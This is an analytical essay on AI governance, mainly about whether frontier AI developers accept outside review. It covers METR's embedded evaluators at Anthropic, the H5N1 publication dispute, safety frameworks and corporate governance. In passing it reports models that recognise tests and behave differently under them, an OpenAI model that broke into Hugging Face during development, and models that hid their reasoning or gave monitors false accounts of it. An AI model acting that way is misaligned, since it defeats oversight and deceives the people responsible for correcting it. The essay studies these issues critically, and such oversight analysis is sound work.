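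Sensible developers might also consider what others have decided. Suppose an action is as likely to be safe as harmful, and each developer judges correctly nine times out of ten. A developer that judges the action safe, knowing nothing else, should be 90 per cent confident. If it then learns that four equally competent developers have independently judged the action harmful, it should lower the chance that the action is safe to about 1 in 730. Anyone who is alone in being willing to do something should therefore doubt their own judgment before everyone else's.

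In AI, this advice is harder to apply because the leading companies are all going ahead. A developer should ask why its rivals are continuing before it takes reassurance from them. A rival that builds a system only because it expects others to build one has not judged the system safe. If every company uses this counterfactual argument, their decisions to continue mainly reflect the race and provide very little evidence about the danger.

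Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this situation should be more willing to follow the group's judgment than their own. If the five developers in the example followed a majority vote, the release would go ahead only if at least three of them were wrong. The chance of that is under 1 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when each can act alone. Giving each developer a veto would be a worse solution, because the curse also applies to blocking a release. If the model were safe and useful, and each developer had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41 per cent.

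A majority can be wrong, especially if its members share the same mistaken assumptions, and a lone dissenter sometimes knows something the others do not. The vote works as calculated only if the developers judge independently and abide by the result. An AI company that believed its rivals were careless would have little reason to let them outvote it.

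## Do scientists and AI developers accept outside review?

A vote among developers can restrain the most over-optimistic of them only if that developer agrees to be outvoted. The same is true of outside review, in which people the developer does not employ or control examine its work. Most scientists and AI companies say they welcome some form of review, but the word covers anything from a friendly conversation to the power to shut a project down. It helps to separate four levels of acceptance:

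- Taking advice: outsiders give an opinion, and the developer decides what to do with it.
- Giving access: outsiders see enough of the work to check what the developer says about it.
- Allowing publication: outsiders can tell the public what they found, even if it is embarrassing.
- Submitting to a veto: outsiders can stop the work or its release.

A developer that is sure of its own goodness can take advice, open its files to reviewers and put up with bad publicity while still making every decision itself. Only a veto forces it to obey a reviewer it believes is wrong. If self-belief distorts judgment, we would therefore expect developers to cooperate until someone asks for a veto, although a company protecting its income would do the same. Giving reviewers more power does not always improve review, because a reviewer with a veto but no access to the developer's files has to guess.

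### The dispute over bird flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, sent papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between mammals. That December the American government's biosecurity board, the NSABB, recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work.

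The board had access to both papers and made its opinion public, but it could only advise. The journals delayed the papers while governments looked for a way to send the withheld details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody found one in time, so in practice the only options were to publish everything or very little.

In January 2012 a group of 40 flu researchers, including both team leaders, began a moratorium on such experiments. Rappert notes that they first promised 60 days but the moratorium lasted a year. Stopping for a year is a real sacrifice for a scientist, and it supports the view that well-meaning people hold back. But the researchers said in their public letter that they needed to explain the work's benefits and precautions better, so they were assuming that the work was worth doing. They also kept control of the moratorium and ended it themselves in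 January 2013, except in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants heard unpublished information about the experiments. They concluded that the journals should publish the papers in full once the question of how to present them to the public was settled. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, so the reviewers were not all outsiders.

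The NSABB met again at the end of March, considered revised papers and new information, and reversed its decision. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, accused the board of looking for a way out. He complained in a letter to the government that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that made the result likely.

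Most of the board thought they had learned something new, and reviewers should change their minds when that happens. But if Osterholm was right, the pressure came mainly from officials who wanted the embarrassment to end and whose agencies had paid for the research. A review can fail in this way even when the scientists are modest about their own judgment.

Only the Dutch government had a veto in the affair. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised paper abroad, under rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier at first planned to send it without one, then applied under protest and received the licence within days. Even though the licence had been granted, Fouchier's institution went to court to challenge the government's power to require one. It may have feared how the precedent would affect other scientists, or thought that scientists should not need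 permission.

### American rules since 2024

The American government's main power over such research comes from funding much of it. It can refuse to fund an experiment more easily than it can stop a scientist from running it with private money.

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that combined the rules for dual-use research of concern with those for experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Lead scientists would still make the first assessment, and their institutions would check it. For the more dangerous category, the federal agency funding the work would also review it before releasing money.

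The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. Under the order, anyone who broke the new rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Some virologists complained that the order's definition of this research was too vague to apply to real projects. Officials did not replace the policy until July 2026, 14 months after the order.

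On paper, the new policy's funding ban and independent review body bring American biologists much closer to an outside veto over their work than they were in 2012. But the review body can only stop projects that are sent to it, and lead scientists must still flag their own work.

### Machine learning researchers before the race

AI researchers were open to review when much less money was at stake. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, and 17 per cent of those contacted responded. Fifty-nine per cent supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact", and 68 per cent wanted the field to give AI safety more priority.

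Eighty-four per cent of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Most therefore did not see openness as the all-or-nothing choice that the reviewers of the H5N1 papers had faced.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as support for review by machine learning institutions. Supporting that is closer to taking advice from colleagues than to accepting an outside veto, and it resembles the biologists' preference for overseeing themselves. The researchers' trust ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations above 2. Researchers working in the United States gave its military 0.73, less than half the American public's score of 1.56. A researcher could therefore sincerely favour review and still reject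 most of the bodies with the legal power to enforce it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Its reviews are some of the best evidence of how a frontier company treats an outsider who disagrees with it.

In May METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's agreement rested partly on evidence that appeared after the model's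 release, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the company seems to have taken at least some of the advice.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document for security specialists. Anthropic also revised an earlier judgment about chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had been too confident in that safeguard, and it reported the mistake itself.

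In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the section's conclusion was right. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

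Anthropic and METR gave the same answer about July 2026, but their reasons matter more than their agreement. A company whose safeguards work can make its next model more capable and still be fairly safe. If it has been safe because its models were limited, each improvement removes some of that protection. METR's reasoning is therefore much less reassuring about 2027.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither. After hearing the company's comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. Publishing such criticism a month before its share offering counts in Anthropic's favour. But the company under review should not have held the veto, because when a company can suppress reviews, the public cannot tell how typical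 the published ones are.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Outsiders cannot see these procedures by testing the model. Finally, models increasingly recognise tests, so they may behave differently in a test than in normal use.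 The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, when testing the finished version could not have helped. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic, with the right to publish their conclusions without a company veto.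 But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The first results appeared on 5 November, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. The staff time equals about six months' work for one person, and Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees.

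METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

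The October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed, appeared without redactions, while the November review, written under better terms, lost much of its evidence to redaction. The difference is understandable, since the October reviewers had read one report and the November team had seen far more that a competitor would want to know. Its greater access made the November team's judgment better informed but harder for outsiders to check. The companies redacted little from METR's earlier pilot, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the cases it identifies, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

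Access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

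The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its best estimate but left out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if a company acts before it is certain, so omitting the uncertainty matters more here than it would in an ordinary forecast. A confident company might round in its own favour like this without noticing, though a company might also do it on purpose.

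SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the evaluators' access was announced, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with METR's connections would have to withdraw from the audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a building with some of them. It accepts no cash from the companies but gets free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It had about 35 employees. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

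METR has twice publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is evidence against the claim that friendship keeps it quiet. Its repeated agreement that the risk is low is less informative, because a captured reviewer would agree, and so would an honest reviewer if the company's models were still fairly harmless. The criticism about staff still holds, as does the criticism about power, since nothing in the published terms lets METR stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

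Outside review may improve a company's behaviour even when the reviewer has no veto. Anthropic found the fourth of its security incidents because, while gathering files for METR, it came across transcripts that its first search had missed.

### The companies and binding law

A developer's attitude to legislation is a better test of whether it would accept a veto than its willingness to invite outside evaluators, because it can withdraw an invitation but can't repeal a law.

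Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models and take licences away from companies that broke the rules. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked legislators to let the state act only after harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

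SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, requires less. Companies must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but no outsider can block a model. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version and that others limited what could pass. Even so, both companies were more comfortable with disclosure than with a regulator who could stop them.

By autumn 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory testing and for a law that would block some models, which amounts to accepting a veto. Then a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz considered it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a similar federal proposal. But it would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate to whom Amodei later replied, objected that some of the wording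 seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous models, and that the federal government would have to meet an extremely high standard to block one itself.

A company drafting a law chooses how much power to give the people who will judge it, so the draft may be better evidence of its attitude to outside review than an essay. If Calvin read the draft correctly, Anthropic wanted a veto to exist but to be very hard to use. Confidence in its own judgment would explain that, but so would fear of giving officials an easy way to ban its products. It had good reason for that fear, because the government had recently labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused the military's terms. The wish to replace many state laws with one federal law also has an innocent explanation, since companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

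Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have better handled both the draft and a letter to Congress. In the letter, the company said its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test and showed no sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that position. The letter matters for outside review because legislators deciding whether to impose a veto depend heavily on companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

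Companies have also made promises to one another and to the government that are not legally binding. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge commits them to giving outside reviewers access, but they still choose who gets it.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the US government apparently asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop a line of research. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. On 2 December three federal bodies announced that American companies had made such discoveries and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat"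 to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA was asking for something close to a veto, though it is not reported to have ordered anything.

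The companies answered in a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published. They did not mention the request or announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer forms of encryption, which they said did not share the weaknesses.

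The companies gave the government access and took its advice on publication, but in public they kept the decision about whether to continue. They may have agreed to more in private. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the statement as pushing back against those who wanted to restrict American companies' research.

They argued mainly that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. The biologists in the British seminars also argued that somebody would do the work anyway. That argument is more persuasive here, because mathematical weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and people who learn of one early can replace the affected system.

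Its strength still depends on how likely an adversary is to find the weakness and how likely the company is to leak it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary has a 30 per cent chance of finding a certain weakness within a year. If a company finds it first, there is a further 2 per cent chance that the discovery leaks, but the warning lets defenders prevent half of the resulting attacks. The chance of a successful attack falls from 30 per cent to about 16. If the adversary's own chance is only 2 per cent, the research leaves the risk at about 2 per cent, and a company more prone to leaks would increase it. Each company has to estimate how well it keeps secrets, and a high opinion of itself could lead it to underestimate the chance of a leak.

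The NSA was also not a neutral reviewer. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want a weakness kept quiet for reasons that have little to do with the public's safety. The public could not judge either side because neither the government nor the companies named an affected algorithm, and Johnson describes the dire speculation about broken encryption that resulted.

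### Good reasons to resist a reviewer

Developers sometimes resist review because the reviewer would do it badly. Suppose that 2 in every 100 planned releases are dangerous, and that a competent reviewer with a veto blocks 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the safe ones. For every 100 planned releases, the reviewer will block an average of 1.6 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones. About three quarters of the vetoes will be mistakes, and developers will rightly complain about them. The veto is still worth having if a dangerous release does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

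If 2 in 100 releases are dangerous, a poor reviewer who blocks 40 per cent of dangerous releases and 20 per cent of safe ones will stop 0.8 dangerous releases and 19.6 safe ones. To justify the veto, allowing a dangerous release would have to be more than 24 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. That might well be true of a release that led to a pandemic or a runaway AI, but developers can still reasonably care who reviews them. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about the evaluators at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

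Outside review also increases the danger of leaks, since each additional reader of a dangerous finding might lose or sell it. Burden is another problem, because most biology is harmless and requiring a long form for every project would teach scientists to fill in forms without thinking. Political misuse may be the most serious worry. A government with the power to block unsafe models could use it to block a model whose maker offended the president, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that more than a theoretical concern.

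Each of these objections has a remedy, which distinguishes them from a plain belief that "we can be trusted". A developer worried about leaks should accept reviewers who have security clearance and work on its premises. One that doubts reviewers' competence should be willing to help choose and train better ones. A short checklist like the one Greene and colleagues suggested would address most of the complaint about burden, and an independent agency whose decisions a court can quickly overturn would reduce the danger of political misuse. A developer that rejects every reviewer, however well designed the review, is objecting to being overruled.

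By this test, Anthropic seems to have made its redactions mostly out of worry about competitors, because it showed METR the evidence before removing it from the published text. Leaving out doubt about the factor of two is harder to justify as secrecy, since rivals would have learned very little from a sentence admitting uncertainty. The draft bill is ambiguous because a high bar obstructs malicious and careful officials equally.

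Another test is whether a developer would want the same reviewer for its rivals. The objection that officials know too little to judge a company's models applies equally to every company. A participant in the British seminars failed this test by objecting that national review would mostly reach scientists whom nobody needed to worry about. Amodei does better, because he has asked for embedded evaluators at every frontier company and admitted them to his own first. But he has not offered METR the power to stop a model, and no government yet has that power under the terms he proposed.

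## Do developers' own rules allow for their being wrong about themselves?

As long as no outsider can stop a company from releasing a model, the strictest limits on a frontier AI developer are mostly ones it wrote itself. People who write rules for themselves tend to imagine themselves at their best when following them. A harder test of the rules is whether they would still work if the people in charge were less careful, or less good, than they think they are.

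Carelessness and bad character need different remedies. A checklist can keep a surgeon from forgetting a step, but it won't stop a surgeon from lying about having done it. Requiring a second signature on every large cheque protects a charity from a dishonest treasurer, as long as the treasurer doesn't choose the second signer.

### Asilomar and the first decision about research of concern

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One fear was that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

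The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

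The weakened bacteria pass the test well, because they would protect the public even if somebody in the laboratory was clumsy. But the organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda so that it could concentrate on accidents. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Although biologists in California could hardly have stopped it, they had written their rules as if members of their profession might make mistakes but would never mean harm.

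No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and the government began to relax its guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated. This history supports having rules that can change. It is weaker evidence for self-governance, because the danger seems to have been smaller than the participants feared, and a more careless profession might also have avoided an epidemic.

The American rules on research of concern had a different weakness. Because institutions assessed only the projects that lead scientists had flagged, they could correct a scientist who worried too much, but not one who worried too little. If scientists flag a share s of the dangerous projects, and the institution recognises a share q of those it sees, the scheme catches

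s × q

If s is 70 per cent and q is 90 per cent, it catches 63 per cent, and a perfect committee would raise that only to 70 per cent. A value of 70 per cent for s is plausible, because three in ten respondents to the 2007 American survey who reported one of the listed kinds of experiment did not consider their work dual use.

In 2014 the government partly fixed this. Scientists at institutions with federal funding had to refer any project that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, however dangerous they thought it was. Scientists are much less likely to be wrong about whether they work with anthrax than about whether their work is dangerous. But the mousepox virus was not on the list. An institution could cover that gap by rechecking a random sample of the projects whose scientists had answered "no", which would also show how good the scientists' judgment was.

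### Who decides at the AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each choose their own capability thresholds and can rewrite them. The companies differ more in who could overrule their leader.

| Company | Who judges whether a model is safe enough | Who could overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its leadership, with comments from outside reviewers | The board, most of which a trust elects |
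| OpenAI | The chief executive or a deputy, on the advice of an internal safety group | The board and a safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body inside the company | Alphabet, its parent company |

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and "a living document". The version in force since July 2026 is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth since February. Its most demanding threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had changed this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. The new wording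 may well be better, but Anthropic is setting the thresholds for its own models.

When a company loosens a rule just before it applies, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company learned that the rule was flawed or found it inconvenient. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by insiders with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The old rule may have been unworkable, but people who trust their colleagues are also likely to discount the risk of theft by employees.

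In its current policy, Anthropic also plans for the possibility that its own leaders will go wrong, which developers rarely do. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry adopt controls to stop malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on use. Anthropic does not promise to adopt these controls itself, but it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. This might catch a rogue engineer, but whether it would catch a chief executive depends on who receives the results.

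Anthropic's main check on its leaders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that its legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests against shareholders' but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust therefore elects four of the seven directors. Its members have included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's arrival in October, as the share offering was about to put the structure under more pressure.

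The trust's majority on the board depends on its seats being filled. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out on 7 October that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees choose their own successors, and neither they nor Anthropic had then published the agreement that governs the trust.

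Shareholders can also change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders amend it without the trustees' consent. Trustees can be wrong too, so a provision like this is reasonable. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that shareholders could use it to strip the trust of its power. The trust looks stronger now than when that essay appeared, because in April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly.

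The founders' control, by contrast, rests on confidence in the founders. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that they vote together through a company called Founder LLC, and that Anthropic's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This protects the mission from impatient investors but doesn't help if the founders are mistaken. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent, with two members who are not founders.

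William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams that studied how to control very capable AI. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he recalls the drafting of the company's first Preparedness Framework in 2023. The draft described "Critical" systems that could endanger humanity, but did not rule out releasing one. A senior executive asked Saunders if he couldn't imagine a situation in which OpenAI would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a ban on releasing such systems, and OpenAI promised not to release models with a high or critical risk unless it could reduce that risk.

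The executive's question shows why such rules need to be firm, since anyone who trusts their own judgment can imagine an exception. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive could override the safety advisers, and OpenAI's 2025 framework kept the final decision with the chief executive or a deputy, subject to reversal by the board. OpenAI's 2023 list of dangers included AI that was extremely good at persuading people, but the 2025 version dropped it as a tracked category. Google DeepMind added a similar danger to its own framework later that year.

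When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not join the company's board, but most of the Foundation's other directors did, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

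When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, the only reason they gave was that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Afterward, Saunders had little trust in the old board's ability to govern or in the leadership's good faith. A board that may have to overrule a popular chief executive needs reasons it can publish and somebody willing to carry out its decision.

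**Google DeepMind.** DeepMind's founders sought legal independence from Google for years, but the talks failed in 2021. Under its February 2025 framework, DeepMind releases a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts the argument that it is safe. This arrangement requires people to believe that Alphabet's management, rather than DeepMind's founders, is unusually good.

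### Hazards that nobody listed

Even if whoever applies a framework judges honestly, the framework can fail because its list of hazards is incomplete. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They work on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but were not speaking for it. Their main complaint was that companies planned for the dangers they could describe and made almost no allowance for having missed one.

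They illustrated this by adding the missing doubts to the companies' sentences. For example, they inserted "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its baseline safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. The difference matters because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability does not show that the model lacks it, and a capable model might even hide it.

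The MIRI writers wanted companies to estimate the chance of missing a danger at each stage. With invented numbers, take a model that really does have one catastrophic ability. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of not having thought of it, a 10 per cent chance of failing to detect it, and a 20 per cent chance that its safeguards fail, the chance that the danger gets through is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 35%

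A company that counted only the weakness of its safeguards would put the risk at 20 per cent. None of the five frameworks included a requirement to estimate total risk or a limit on how much remaining risk the company would accept. Collman and colleagues contrast this with the oil industry, whose accident investigations try to document unexpected dangers, and with NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

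They also found that Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. That reason is honest, but poor understanding calls for more caution, since the danger may be larger than it looks.

The MIRI writers' criticism doesn't depend on their view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, although that view means no framework of this kind would satisfy them. A better objection to the criticism is that a number with no data behind it can look more scientific than an honest "low". But numbers would at least let outsiders check how good a company's forecasts had been, which they can't do with "low".

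Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism. Its August 2026 report includes arguments about misalignment that its tests may have missed, and lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report still sums up the risk in words. Collman and colleagues wrote that they could only guess what mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism explained these gaps in the frameworks. They therefore provide good evidence of overconfidence, but little evidence on whether benevolence caused it.

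### The companies' reasons for flexibility

GovAI recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that the financial promise had disappeared by 2025. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, mainly because it did not want to stop while less careful rivals continued.

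Anthropic also argues that AI changes too fast for it to specify years ahead which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will work. The history of recombinant DNA supports this, since keeping the 1976 guidelines unchanged would have hindered a great deal of harmless research. A company that can't correct a bad rule may also start to ignore it.

According to Semafor, a board member defended the change as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is awkward because Odysseus had his sailors tie him up knowing that he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and he told them beforehand to ignore any order to release him. Anthropic's promise to pause failed because the company that made it could also withdraw it.

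Some outsiders felt misled. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitments as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. That last view goes too far, because a company that has published a rule still has to announce that it is dropping the rule.

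Revisions that mostly loosen a company's rules suggest that it is rationalising, because a company that was simply learning would sometimes find its old rules too weak. Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave up the promise to pause and narrowed its security standard, but it also added regular risk reports and gave its trust more power.

### Staff who disagree

Employees act as a check on developers, although no framework gives them that role. The best AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that loses them may fall behind. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that researchers were using this leverage to challenge their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees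 also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a California bill on independent auditing that it backed at the last minute.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions followed from how quickly its technology was advancing. Political pressure was also growing, so the researchers may have been pushing for a change that was already coming. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. If the allegation was true, OpenAI had a good reason to fire them, but staff considering speaking out could still have taken the firings as a warning.

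Employees' dissent soon extended to the models themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. The models were hard to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

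OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's employees may have influenced the release pause it announced six days later, though Amodei already wanted a slower pace.

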